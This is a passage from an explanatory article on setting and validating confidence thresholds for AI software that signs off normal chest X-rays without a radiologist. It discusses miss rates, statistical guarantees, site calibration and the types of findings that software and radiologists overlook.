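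The 95.4% is also approximate. With 14 critical misses, the radiologists' true critical miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.9% of abnormal X-rays, so the software could match them at a point well above or below 95.4%. A hospital should leave a margin from that figure when setting the threshold.

A bigger problem is that the study compared software reading every X-ray with radiologists reading every X-ray. In an autonomous service, the software signs off some X-rays and radiologists read the rest, so patients are exposed to the errors of both. At 95.4% sensitivity, the software would sign off 14 critically abnormal X-rays, and the radiologists would still miss any of their own 14 that the software sent to them. The total would range from 14 if both had missed the same X-rays, which is no better than radiologists alone, to 28 if they had missed entirely different ones. It can fall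 below 14 only if radiologists read more accurately when they have fewer X-rays.

A better limit is therefore on serious findings that a radiologist would have reported but that are in X-rays the software signs off as normal. Two X-rays published by RSNA show the difference. A 49-year-old woman had a faint new rib fracture, which the software missed at every threshold. The original report had missed it too, so autonomous reporting would have changed nothing for her. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The software would have signed off her X-ray as normal at 98.0% sensitivity, but would have sent it to a radiologist at 99.0%.

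*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models how software and radiologists work together in mammography, using the accuracy of each and the correlation between their scores. Its results suggest that software that rules out some cases and flags others can improve on radiologists alone, even when it is no more accurate than they are. If the software only signs off normal X-rays, though, the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms or more careful reading of the remaining X-rays, because nobody reads the ones it signs off.

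Nash and colleagues propose a related test, that autonomous software should be no worse than the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for people who report chest X-rays. Before running this test, a hospital should decide how many extra serious misses it would accept, and then require the upper end of the uncertainty range for extra serious misses to stay below that number. Otherwise, worse software could pass because the study was too small to detect a significant difference.

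### Lowest expected harm

The most complete rule compares the harm that a sign-off may cause with the cost of having a person read the X-ray. The hospital should sign off an X-ray only if

p × d × H < C

The confidence threshold belongs at the score where p reaches its highest acceptable value, C / (d × H). Here p is the share of X-rays with that score that are abnormal, d is the chance that a radiologist would notice the abnormality, and H is the harm of missing it. C is the burden of a reading, including the radiologist's time, unnecessary tests after false alarms, and the delay to other patients in the queue.

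Researchers use similar rules elsewhere in medicine. *Radiation-Preserving Selective Imaging for Pediatric Hip Dysplasia* (2025) assigns one penalty to the radiation from X-raying a child's hip and another to skipping the X-ray when the hip is abnormal. Skipping is worthwhile if the penalty for skipping, multiplied by the chance of an abnormality, is less than the radiation penalty. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) weighs a fixed penalty for each case sent to a person against the penalties for the software's errors.

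If a hospital considers an average miss as bad as 20 unnecessary readings, and assumes that a radiologist would have caught every missed finding, it should sign off X-rays with a given score only if fewer than 5% of them are abnormal. At the Danish 99.0% threshold, 3.4% of all sign-offs were abnormal, which is below that limit, but the rate was 6.3% (11 of 176) among the X-rays signed off at this threshold but not at the 99.9% one. Signing off those X-rays would save 176 readings but do as much harm as 220 unnecessary ones, so the hospital would do better with a threshold closer to the strictest one.

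The value of 20 is invented, and a hospital would need much higher values for serious findings. A separate value for each grade of miss would make the rule more realistic but require many more examples of each grade.

A hospital can't use the abnormality score directly as p, even though the score often runs from 0 to 1. In *TRUST*, a study of screening mammograms, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) do not treat their software's scores as probabilities of cancer, because they trained it on a mix of cancers and normal cases that differs from the screening population's. A hospital can instead estimate p by grouping its own X-rays by score and counting the abnormal ones in each group. Very few low-scoring X-rays will be abnormal, so the estimate will be least certain in the range where the hospital needs it.

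### How much evidence 99.9% needs

The Danish study's sensitivity of 99.9% is based on one miss among 1,231 abnormal X-rays. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well, runs from about 99.5% to almost 100%. The true miss rate could therefore be as high as 0.45%, more than five times the measured 0.08%. The study's published intervals of 21% to 28%, 43% to 51% and 49% to 56% are for specificity and don't measure this uncertainty.

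Even with no misses, 1,231 abnormal X-rays would be too few to show that the miss rate is below 0.1%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n abnormal X-rays is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three), so the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for 1,231 X-rays would be 0.24%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 abnormal X-rays if the software misses none, about 4,700 if it misses one, and about 6,300 if it misses two.

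These numbers count only the abnormal X-rays. At the Danish hospitals, where 63% of X-rays were abnormal, a study would need almost 4,800 consecutive X-rays to include 3,000 abnormal ones. In primary care, where perhaps 20% are abnormal, it would need 15,000, and specialists would have to read them all. Researchers can save work by collecting X-rays with known abnormalities. But if they find them through old reports, they leave out abnormalities that the radiologists missed, and the test becomes too easy.

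Lower sensitivities are easier to establish. In the earlier Danish study of ChestLink, the sensitivity of 99.1% had a confidence interval from 98.3% to 99.6%, which supports a claim of at least 98% but not 99.9%.

### Choosing and testing a threshold on the same X-rays

The confidence interval also assumes that the threshold was fixed before the test. The Danish researchers set their thresholds using the same X-rays they used to measure the specificities, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

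Suppose researchers raise the threshold as far as they can while missing only one of 1,231 abnormal X-rays, which puts it at the second-lowest score. The 1,231 scores divide the scale into 1,232 gaps, and a new abnormal X-ray from the same population is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the gaps lie below the threshold, so the expected miss rate in new patients is 2 in 1,232, or 0.16%, twice the rate the researchers measured. A threshold chosen this way has about a 65% chance of having a true miss rate above 0.1%.

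With 12 misses, the same calculation gives 13 in 1,232, or 1.06%, instead of the measured 0.97%, so the measured rate is only slightly optimistic. The optimism is greatest at the strictest thresholds, which a cautious hospital would want, because one or two X-rays determine the result there.

*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) gives an example from another field, software that rules out cancer in breast tissue during surgery. The researchers chose a threshold at which the software ruled out cancer in 68 of 101 cases with no misses, a negative predictive value of 100%. At three other centres, it ruled out cancer in 1,062 of 1,994 cases with a negative predictive value of 98.9%, so about 12 were wrong. By the rule of three, 68 correct results with no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%, so the later misses should not have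 been a surprise.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of X-rays and test it on another. *Fragility-aware Classification* does this by applying the chosen thresholds unchanged to new data. A hospital can also test a threshold that the maker has already fixed. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* covers 920 patients and tests a chest X-ray product whose maker had set the threshold at 50 on a scale of 100 before the study. This avoided the optimism that comes from choosing and testing a threshold on the same X-rays, but the researchers could not see scores of 50 or below, so they could not test a different threshold. A hospital that wants to choose its own threshold should check that the maker will supply every score.

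### Different patients need different thresholds

Even a well-tested threshold can be wrong for a particular clinic. The following table shows the expected results for 10,000 X-rays in three settings, assuming a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 47%, which are close to the Danish results at the middle threshold.

| Share of X-rays that are normal | Signed off | Misses | Share of normal reports that are wrong |
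|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in some primary care | 3,780 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 50%, a mixed service | 2,400 | 50 | 2.1% |
| 28%, as in the 2023 Danish study | 1,388 | 72 | 5.2% |

The hospital in the last row gets less than half as many sign-offs as the primary care service and more than three times as many misses. It could use the strictest Danish threshold, which has a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 24.5%. That would cut the share of normal reports that are wrong to about 1.0%, still twice the primary care figure, and the software would sign off only 6.9% of the X-rays. A hospital that takes X-rays from both GPs and wards could use a separate threshold for each group, or use the software for GP patients only.

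These figures assume that sensitivity stays at 99% everywhere. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) found that it can vary a lot. The researchers ran detection software on 15,786 routine X-rays from a Munich university hospital, and a radiologist checked 200 from inpatients and 200 from outpatients. At the vendor's default threshold, the software detected fluid around the lungs in 76.3% of affected inpatients but only 46.8% of affected outpatients, who may have had smaller collections of fluid. At a clinic with healthier patients, the software could therefore miss a larger share of abnormal X-rays, even if there are fewer of them, and the 0.5% in the table could be too low.

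The Munich team also looked for better thresholds. They lowered the threshold for each finding until a further one-point gain in sensitivity would have increased the share of flagged X-rays by more than one point. For fluid around the lungs, this gave thresholds of 0.033 for inpatients and 0.009 for outpatients, compared with the vendor's 0.145, and raised sensitivity among outpatients to 87.2%. For lung nodules, the best threshold for inpatients was higher than the vendor's, but that result is based on only about 11 inpatients with nodules.

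Rudolph and colleagues wanted to improve detection, not sign off X-rays. Their rule would be a poor one for autonomous reporting because it gives one point of sensitivity the same weight as one point of extra reading. But their results show how separate thresholds for each finding could limit autonomous reporting. At the outpatient thresholds, the software flagged 70% of outpatient X-rays for consolidation alone. If it could sign off an X-ray only when every finding was below its threshold, it could sign off at most 30%, and it would still miss one in eight collections of fluid.

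### Site-specific calibration

Site-specific calibration is meant to account for differences in patients and X-ray machines between hospitals. The vendor runs the software on a sample of the hospital's own X-rays and sets the threshold from their scores. Smith and colleagues describe how Behold.ai did this for red dot in two NHS trusts. It used 1,004 X-rays from July and August 2021 for Somerset, and 984 from October and November 2022 for Calderdale and Huddersfield. The trusts had different equipment. In the later study, nearly half of Somerset's X-rays came from Samsung machines, and nearly half of Calderdale and Huddersfield's from Kodak machines.

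A sample of about 1,000 X-rays is large enough to predict the workload but not to establish safety. If 20% of the sample scores below a threshold, the true share that the software signs off is probably between 17.5% and 22.5%, provided the mix of patients stays the same. But if half of the 1,000 are abnormal and the software misses none, the miss rate among abnormal X-rays could still be as high as 0.6%. Calibration on this scale can show that the software behaves roughly as expected at a new hospital, but the evidence for a very low miss rate has to come from larger studies or auditing after the software is in use.

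The sample should also resemble the X-rays the software will read. Somerset began using red dot in December 2022, about 16 months after its calibration sample, which came entirely from the summer. A new machine or a winter wave of pneumonia could have changed the scores by then. A better sample would be recent and include X-rays from each season, machine and group of patients.

The two trusts signed off different shares of X-rays in live use. For the published study, Smith and colleagues adjusted both thresholds afterwards so that each trust signed off 20%, and they report low miss rates at these adjusted thresholds. This makes the two sites easy to compare, but a hospital should not choose its threshold this way. To sign off 20% of all X-rays, the software must recognise about a third of the normal ones at a hospital where 60% are normal, but about two thirds at a hospital where only 30%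 are. The second hospital would need a much higher threshold to reach 20%, and would probably have more misses.

A test of another version of the Danish study's software gives a further reason to calibrate. Storey and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35% at five NHS sites, while the Danish study found a specificity of 52.7% at a slightly higher sensitivity of 98.0%. Part of the gap may come from the NHS trial's use of radiology reports as the first reference standard, or from the vendor's special scoring for the Danish study. Even so, a hospital that expected the Danish results could have got a much lower specificity.

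### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Some recent methods set a threshold with a mathematical limit on its error rate. The published examples use other kinds of medical image, but a hospital could apply the same methods to chest X-rays.

Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, use a method called conformal risk control to decide which automated readings of retinal photographs need no human review. For chest X-rays, a hospital would score n X-rays with known answers and count the misses, m, at each possible threshold. It would then use the highest threshold for which

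(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

Choosing the threshold on the same data used to estimate the miss rate makes that rate look too low, and adding one to the misses corrects for this. It also means a small sample can't support a very low rate. If the permitted rate is 0.1% of all X-rays processed, a sample the size of Somerset's would be just large enough if the software missed nothing, because 1 ÷ 1,005 is slightly less than 0.1%. A sample the size of Calderdale and Huddersfield's would be slightly too small even with no misses.

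The limit applies to misses per X-ray processed, which is the lowest of the three miss rates. *RetinaGuard* allowed unsafe decisions in up to 5% of all cases, and its system accepted about 38% of cases without review. Up to 13% of the accepted decisions could therefore be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The paper also describes a procedure that limits the error rate among accepted cases, which is closer to what a doctor who receives a normal report needs to know.

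Another weakness is that conformal risk control limits only the average miss rate over many possible calibration samples. If a hospital applied the formula to abnormal X-rays only, it would need 999 of them with no misses to set a limit of 0.1%, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. But if many hospitals did this, about 37% of them could have a true miss rate above 0.1%, balanced by lower rates at the others. The rule of three keeps that share to 5%. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of software that judges videos of gallbladder surgery, compares the two kinds of protection. The stricter kind is more useful for a single hospital deciding whether to switch on a product.

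Shafie and colleagues use the stricter kind for mammograms. They calculate an upper limit, with 99% confidence, on the share of cancers among the cases that the software dismisses. They also recalculate the threshold repeatedly during training and penalise the software when a cancer scores close to it. In a set of 11,913 examinations, this training method raised the share of dismissed cases from 7.0% to 14.3% at a target of catching 98% of cancers. When they trained the software on that set and tested it on women from a Canadian screening programme, it dismissed 13.0% of cases, compared with 19.7% when they trained and tested it on the Canadian data. Only 2.5% of the cases in the Canadian data were cancers, so even dismissing cases at random would give a low share of cancers among those dismissed. A hospital would therefore have to compare any such limit with the share of cancers in the whole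 population.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that can easily fail in a hospital. Conformal risk control assumes that new X-rays come from the same mix as the calibration sample. A new machine, a software update or an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease breaks this assumption, and Sulman and colleagues acknowledge that related methods have proved unreliable in medical imaging when the patients or images change. Leaving out difficult cases breaks it too. *ConfTriage* (2026) offers a guarantee for software that assesses lung nodules on CT, but it excludes nodules that radiologists had rated as midway between benign and malignant. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the nodules doctors would most want help with.

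The exact limit that Shafie and colleagues use also assumes that each case is independent, so they count each examination once, even though it includes several images. A hospital should likewise not count five X-rays of the same patient as five separate successes.

A guarantee for all patients may also hide a high error rate in a small group. *When accuracy hides risk* therefore sets separate limits for cases on which experts disagreed and for six groups of videos, defined by equipment vendor or country, that each had at least 60 suitable examples. A chest X-ray service could do the same for older patients or for each machine, but would need a large enough sample for every group.

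Finally, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels in the calibration sample. If these come from old radiology reports, a finding that both the radiologist and the AI missed counts as a correct sign-off, and the hospital could set a threshold at which the AI misses more cancers than the guarantee appears to allow.

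## Which abnormalities are missed, and how much they matter

A statistical guarantee can limit how many abnormal X-rays the software reports as normal, but the harm also depends on which abnormalities it misses. A missed tumour can do more harm than a missed rib fracture, because the tumour keeps growing and most broken ribs heal without treatment. The largest analysis of missed abnormalities comes from the silent trial by Storey and colleagues, which ran for 12 months at five NHS hospital sites.

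### From about 750 disagreements to 31 significant misses

The software was Annalise CXR Enterprise, which Plesner's group had also tested in Denmark. It classified 50,661 of the 63,083 X-rays as abnormal and 12,422 as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, it had a sensitivity of 97% and a negative predictive value of 94%. As in Oulu, language software had labelled the reports as normal or abnormal.

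Both the AI and the report classed the X-ray as normal in 18.5% of all cases, or about 11,670. That leaves roughly 750 X-rays (720 to 780, because the 18.5% is rounded) that the AI called normal but whose reports were labelled abnormal. Experts reviewed the disagreements and excluded 412 in which the language software had misread the report. If all 412 came from this group, about 340 real disagreements remained, and the experts judged 31 of them to be clinically significant misses.

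| What counts as a miss | Misses | Per X-ray called normal | Per X-ray processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report has an abnormal label | about 750 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Same, without label errors | about 340 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Experts find a clinically significant miss | 31 | 0.25% | 0.05% |

The published rate of 0.05% is per X-ray processed. Among X-rays called normal, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. Because this estimate is based on only 31 cases, the true rate is probably between one in 590 and one in 280.

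The number of significant misses depends more on the experts' judgement than on this statistical uncertainty. They dismissed about 310 of the 340 real disagreements, presumably because the finding was harmless or the radiologist had read too much into the image. If one in ten of those dismissals was wrong, the number of significant misses would double.

A radiologist had reported each of the 31 missed findings, but an autonomous normal report would have left them out. They are therefore a good measure of what patients would lose, at about six findings a year per site. As in Oulu, though, the count excludes findings that both the radiologist and the AI missed. If one in 1,000 of the 11,670 X-rays that both called normal contained a significant finding, there would be 12 more misses, and the rate would rise to about 0.35%.

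The trial tested the software for triage, not for reporting X-rays without a radiologist. Storey and colleagues concluded that hospitals could give nearly a fifth of X-rays a lower priority for reporting. A radiologist would still read those X-rays, so a finding missed by the AI would delay the patient's report, whereas with autonomous reporting it would make the report wrong.

The software's settings may differ too. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains that Annalise's triage function prioritises X-rays solely by whether they contain findings that each hospital has chosen in advance. A hospital might reasonably leave an old fracture or an enlarged heart off its urgent list. If it then used the same list for autonomous reporting, the software would report X-rays with those findings as normal.

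### Four serious findings among 584 sign-offs

Most of the 31 misses were subtle lesions or lesions overlapped by other structures. An earlier study of red dot, *Diagnosis of normal chest radiographs using an autonomous deep-learning algorithm* (Dyer, Dillard and colleagues, 2021), found some misses that sound more obvious. It reported on 584 high-confidence normals, 15% of an unselected set of X-rays. All seven researchers were affiliated with Behold.ai.

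The software was right about 97.7% of the 584 X-rays it called normal, so about 13 were abnormal. According to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, four of the 584 had critical findings: a lung nodule, two lung masses and a consolidation. A mass is by convention more than 3 cm across, so the software can miss large abnormalities too.

Four in 584 is one in 146, almost three times the rate in the silent trial. But with so few cases the true rate could be from 0.2% to 1.7%, and the two studies may have used different thresholds for a serious finding. When two NHS trusts later used red dot on GP patients, it signed off 930 X-rays, and the auditing radiologists considered none of its 36 misses clinically significant. That sample is too small to rule out a rate of 0.3%, so all three results are compatible with about one significant miss in 400 sign-offs.

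### The missed findings and where they were

The table lists individual misses from the published studies, with their likely consequences. It shows the range of findings that software misses, but not how common each type of miss is, because researchers tend to publish the most instructive images.

| Missed finding | Place | Study | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule of 2 mm | Right lung | Dyer and colleagues, 2022 | Probably none |
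| Faint shadow that proved to be cancer | Left upper chest | *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* | Late cancer diagnosis |
| Mass, confirmed by CT | Root of the left lung | Schalekamp and colleagues | Late diagnosis, possibly of cancer |
| Tumour resembling a pleural plaque | Lining of the lung | RSNA, 2024 | Late diagnosis |
| Small consolidation, not confirmed by CT | Beside the heart, on the right | Schalekamp and colleagues | Late treatment, if it was pneumonia |
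| Very faint pneumonia | Mainly the lower lungs | RSNA, 2023 | Late treatment |
| Slightly increased density (four cases) | One or both lungs | Keski-Filppula and colleagues | Late treatment of a mild pneumonia |
| Slightly enlarged heart (four cases) | Heart | Keski-Filppula and colleagues | Later tests for heart disease, rarely urgent |
| Small collection of fluid | Around the left lung | Keski-Filppula and colleagues | Usually minor |
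| New rib fracture | Rib | RSNA, 2024 | Usually heals, but the patient's pain goes unexplained |
| Scoliosis | Spine | Dyer and colleagues, 2022 | None |
| Catheter possibly in the wrong vein | Centre of the chest | RSNA, 2024 | A doctor may need to move it |

The software in the second Danish study missed the catheter, like the tumour, only at its loosest published threshold.

A frontal X-ray flattens the depth of the chest into one image, so an abnormality is visible only if it stands out from whatever is in front of and behind it. A small soft-tissue nodule absorbs little more radiation than the lung around it. Ribs cross much of the lung, and a blood vessel pointing at the detector can look just like a nodule.

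Harmless nodules are often easier to see than dangerous ones, because many are old scars that contain calcium, which absorbs X-rays strongly. Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, measured how well Qure.ai's qXR detected nodules that radiologists had overlooked. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.71 for harmless calcified nodules and 0.55 for clinically important ones without calcium. These were unusually hard cases, but a second reader would be most useful for cases like these. The software also resizes each image before analysing it, which may blur the smallest nodules.

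The root of the lung, or hilum, is also difficult to assess because the main airways and large blood vessels enter the lung there, and their normal size varies from person to person. A tumour may only make the area look slightly fuller than on the other side. At Frimley Health, one such fullness proved harmless, but the Dutch patient had a mass.

Woznitza and colleagues report that reviewers in the LungIMPACT trial examined X-rays on which qXR and the human report disagreed. The software had missed an enlarged hilum on 169 of them, and 33 of these (20%) were from patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. The share was 6% for missed nodules (20 of 343) and below 1% for missed opacities (9 of 1,395) and enlarged hearts (4 of 799). The software may have marked something else on many of these X-rays, in which case it would not have signed them off. Even so, a service that audits its misses should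 treat one missed enlarged hilum as more serious than several missed enlarged hearts.

The heart hides part of the left lung, and the lungs extend down behind the diaphragm, where the liver and stomach obscure them. Pneumonia next to the heart may show only as blurring along part of the heart's edge, as it did in the Danish man with chest pain. Fluid around the lung collects first in the deep recess at the back, so a side view shows it before a frontal view does.

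Faint opacities are hard to judge even when nothing covers them, because a shallow breath or overlying breast tissue can produce the same haze as mild pneumonia. Keski-Filppula and colleagues argue that missing such opacities does little harm because doctors base the diagnosis and treatment of pneumonia mostly on the patient's condition. That is reasonable for a patient with a fever and a cough, but less reassuring for an elderly patient with few symptoms, whose doctor may have requested the X-ray because the examination was inconclusive.

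Readers judge heart size by comparing the heart's width with the chest's, and both change with posture and breathing, so slight enlargement is often a borderline finding. It rarely needs immediate treatment, except when the cause is fluid in the sac around the heart. Bone lesions are easy to overlook because ribs curve away from the detector, a fresh fracture may not shift the bone, and the heart covers much of the spine on a frontal view.

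### How often radiologists miss findings

Radiologists overlook the same kinds of findings as AI does. Estimates of how often they do so vary more than fiftyfold, mainly because some researchers search for missed findings much more thoroughly than others.

The lowest figure comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, in which an Oxipit product checked 25,104 X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands after radiologists had signed the reports. The hospitals confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, or 0.14% of the X-rays. These were 25 nodules, six small pneumothoraces (air around the lung) and four consolidations. More than half of the nodules were at least 1 cm across. The miss rate was 0.1% at the general hospital and 0.3% at the cancer centre.

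The software's rate of 0.05% in the silent trial isn't directly comparable with these radiologists' much higher rate, because the radiologists made the final decision on every X-ray, while the software would have made it on only a fifth of them. About 16,400 of the Dutch reports were normal. If all 35 misses were in these, the radiologists missed a relevant finding in 0.21% of their normal reports, close to the software's 0.25%. The software would have reported only the X-rays it rated clearest, while the radiologists had to report the doubtful ones as well, so on the same X-rays they would probably have missed fewer findings than the software.

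Both figures are too low, because the silent trial counted a miss only if a radiologist had reported the finding, and the Dutch study counted one only if the software had detected it. The Oxipit product could flag only seven kinds of finding. The vendor's radiologist then spent an average of about three seconds on each disagreement.

Kaviani and colleagues searched much more thoroughly. They had two chest radiologists examine 2,407 X-rays that radiologists in India and the United States had reported as normal, without seeing the AI's results. The two identified 410 unreported findings in 342 of the X-rays, or one in seven. Nodules were again the most common, at 177, followed by scars and small areas of collapsed lung (67), consolidations (62) and enlarged hearts (35).

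The paper gives conflicting counts of the clinically important findings, 312 in the abstract and 273 in the results, and some of its percentages fit a total of 303. Whichever is right, there was about one important finding for every eight or nine normal reports. This seems too high to be the rate of serious error, since the patients were 39 years old on average, "important" included findings of only borderline importance, and the two specialists knew they were looking for missed findings. Another study, which the Dutch paper cites, found relevant missed abnormalities in 103 of 4,208 X-rays with normal reports (2.4%), which may be closer to the true rate.

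A hospital therefore can't compare a human miss rate from one study with a software miss rate from another, because differences in how the studies looked for misses could alone make either rate look ten times better. The comparison is fair only if the same experts check both on the same X-rays, as in the two Danish studies.

*Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* (Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues, 2022), the group's other study, gives a better idea of the consequences. It covers 279 reports that US hospitals later corrected because a finding was missing or on the wrong side. In 34 cases with a nodule, the correction led to a CT scan. Two of the nodules (6%) were malignant, one was benign on biopsy and 31 did not change. The share of later cancers among the nodules that qXR missed in LungIMPACT was also 6%, although two cases are too few to give the match much weight.

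### Do software and radiologists miss the same X-rays?

Autonomous reporting would do patients no extra harm if the software missed only what a radiologist would also miss. Dyer and colleagues made a similar claim about red dot's misses in 2022. Red dot signed off 28 abnormal X-rays as normal, and in each case one of the first two radiologists had also called the X-ray normal before a third decided it was abnormal.

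This does show that the X-rays red dot missed were difficult. One radiologist called the X-ray normal and the other called it abnormal on only 534 of the 2,258 abnormal X-rays (24%), yet all 28 misses were among those 534. However, because one of the two radiologists recognised each missed X-ray as abnormal, radiologists would have caught about 14 of the 28 in ordinary practice, where one person reads each X-ray.

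The study's comparison of negative predictive values, 96.0% for red dot and 89.1% for the radiologists, has a similar weakness. Red dot's figure covers 751 X-rays that it selected, while the radiologists' figure covers everything they called normal. On those 751 X-rays, each radiologist would have missed about 14 abnormalities, or 1.9%, compared with 3.7% for red dot. The radiologists would also have called some of the normal X-rays abnormal, but these percentages don't count those errors.

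LungIMPACT shows how often the AI and the human report missed the same lung cancers. The table groups its 558 cancers by AI result and human report, and gives the median time from X-ray to diagnosis.

| | Human report abnormal | Human report normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI result abnormal | 450 (38 days) | 53 (106 days) |
| AI result normal | 22 (50 days) | 33 (177 days) |

If the AI and the human reporters had erred independently, about eight or nine of these cancer X-rays would have been called normal by both. The actual number was 33. The human report was normal for 60% of the cancer X-rays that the AI called normal, but for only 11% of those it called abnormal.

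Part of this overlap must come from cancers that nobody could have seen on the X-ray. Part may come from the study design, because the reporters could see the AI's result and may have been reassured when it was normal. The categories are also broad, since an X-ray counted as abnormal if the AI or the reporter noted any abnormality, even one unrelated to the cancer. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error.

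The 22 cancers that the human found and the AI missed (lower left cell) matter most for autonomous reporting. They make up 4% of all the cancers. These patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days. If the AI's normal result had been final, some of them might have waited as long as the 33 patients whose X-rays both the AI and the human called normal. A stricter threshold might have sent some of the 22 to a human, but the published figures do not include the AI's scores.

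Radiologists and AI may miss fewer of the same findings when the radiologists work without it. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* used X-rays from a large American screening trial, which radiologists had read long before such software existed. They had missed eight of 65 nodules or masses without calcium, and the software found seven of the eight. *A Systematic Review* of AI for finding lung nodules describes another study, in which radiologists found 68 nodules that the software missed, the software found 91 that radiologists missed, and neither found the nodules in another 89 patients.

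The share of human misses that software can catch also depends on how the misses were found. In the American study of corrected reports, qXR detected 96% of the missed or mislabelled findings. In the international study of normal reports, it detected 53% of the missed findings (69 of 131, by the abstract's count). A hospital can correct a report only after someone notices the error, so the findings in the American study were probably easier to see.

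The 96% also leaves out 302 corrected reports, more than the 279 it covers. The researchers excluded the 302 because qXR could not assess the findings involved, which were misplaced tubes and other devices, hernias through the diaphragm, broken collarbones and upper arms, and calcium deposits in the heart. If qXR had caught none of these, it would have caught about 46% of all 581. An autonomous system might still send such X-rays to a human because of something else in the image, but it can't be relied on to do so.

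### Are the software's misses graver?

In the second Danish study, the software made more critical misses than the radiologists at the same sensitivity. Plesner attributed this to the radiologists' knowledge of the patient's situation. He concluded in RSNA's press release that to report normal X-rays without lowering the standard of care, software needs a higher sensitivity than a radiologist.

The explanation is plausible. If a patient has pain on the left side after a fall, the radiologist will inspect the left ribs closely. A slight haze is more concerning in a patient with a fever than in someone having a routine check. Software that receives only the image can't use this context to be more sensitive where a miss would be most dangerous.

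But the study did not test this explanation, for example by withholding the referral from the radiologists. The way it matched the two readers may also account for some of the difference. The study counted as misses any harmless findings that radiologists had deliberately left out. To match that total, the researchers had to loosen the software's threshold, so it missed more findings of every kind, including critical ones. If they had first removed the deliberate omissions from the radiologists' total, the threshold would have been stricter and the software would have missed fewer critical findings.

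Knowing the patient's history doesn't prevent serious misses either. One of the Dutch patients in the double-reading study was a 63-year-old with ovarian cancer, who had an X-ray to see how far the disease had spread. The report was normal, but the software then marked a nodule in the right upper lung, which was a metastasis. A 20-year-old man in the same study had chest pain after COVID-19, and the radiologist missed a small pneumothorax. In the Danish study, enlarged lymph nodes at the lung roots of a 30-year-old woman were missing from the report, while the software flagged the X-ray at every threshold.

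The doctor who requested the X-ray knows why it was needed, and can make up for some of the clinical context the software lacks. A GP who hears crackles in the chest of a feverish patient may prescribe antibiotics despite a normal report. A small tumour may cause no signs that a GP could find on examination, and a cough that has lasted a month can easily be mistaken for the after-effects of a cold. The software's lack of context is therefore likely to harm patients with early cancer more than those with pneumonia, even if the software misses both equally often.

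## Rare and unlabelled diseases that pass as normal

Most of the misses described so far were nodules, pneumonia and other common findings, which developers train their software to detect. Unseen diseases, however, have no label or almost no examples in the training data. The software may give an X-ray showing one of them the same score as a normal X-ray, and then no workable threshold will separate the two.

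### How an unlisted disease becomes "normal"

Developers usually start from a list of findings. According to Smith and colleagues, radiologists labelled red dot's training X-rays with 45 classes of abnormality, and an X-ray with none of these labels counted as normal. Oxipit's language software recognises 75 findings in radiologists' reports, according to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, but ChestLink's scores may be based on a different list. Even a long list covers only a small part of what a chest X-ray can show. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 4,500 radiological findings.

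Lin and colleagues found this problem in the data for their chest X-ray software competition. The collection originally had 14 labels, and "No Finding" meant only that none of them applied. When the list was extended to 26, some "No Finding" X-rays turned out to be candidates for one of the 12 new labels. The organisers replaced the category with "Normal", which required a report without any disease or abnormality of the heart or lungs. Other public collections have similar gaps. A comparison in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) lists no fracture label for the large collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 54% of the X-rays have "no finding", so that group would include an X-ray showing only a broken rib.

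Software of this type has one output for each listed finding. Training moves each output towards 1 if the X-ray has that label and towards 0 if it does not. An X-ray that shows only an unlisted disease is labelled 0 for every finding, so training moves its outputs towards those of a healthy chest. If the disease is absent from the training data, the outputs depend on whether it resembles a listed finding.

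Of the 36 abnormal X-rays that Red dot reported as normal in the two NHS trusts, four are possible examples because their abnormalities fitted none of the existing classes. Three showed an azygos lobe, a harmless variation in the shape of the right lung, and the fourth showed a windpipe displaced to one side. The auditors did not consider any of the four clinically significant, but a displaced windpipe can be a sign of a mass or a collapsed lung.

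### Why a stricter threshold does not help

A network reduces each image to features, which are numerical measures of the patterns in it, and calculates its score from them. Training favours features that help distinguish the labelled groups, so the network may not keep a feature that would reveal only some other disease.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with everyday photographs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a standard test for unfamiliar images, based on distance from the training examples, did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.537. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

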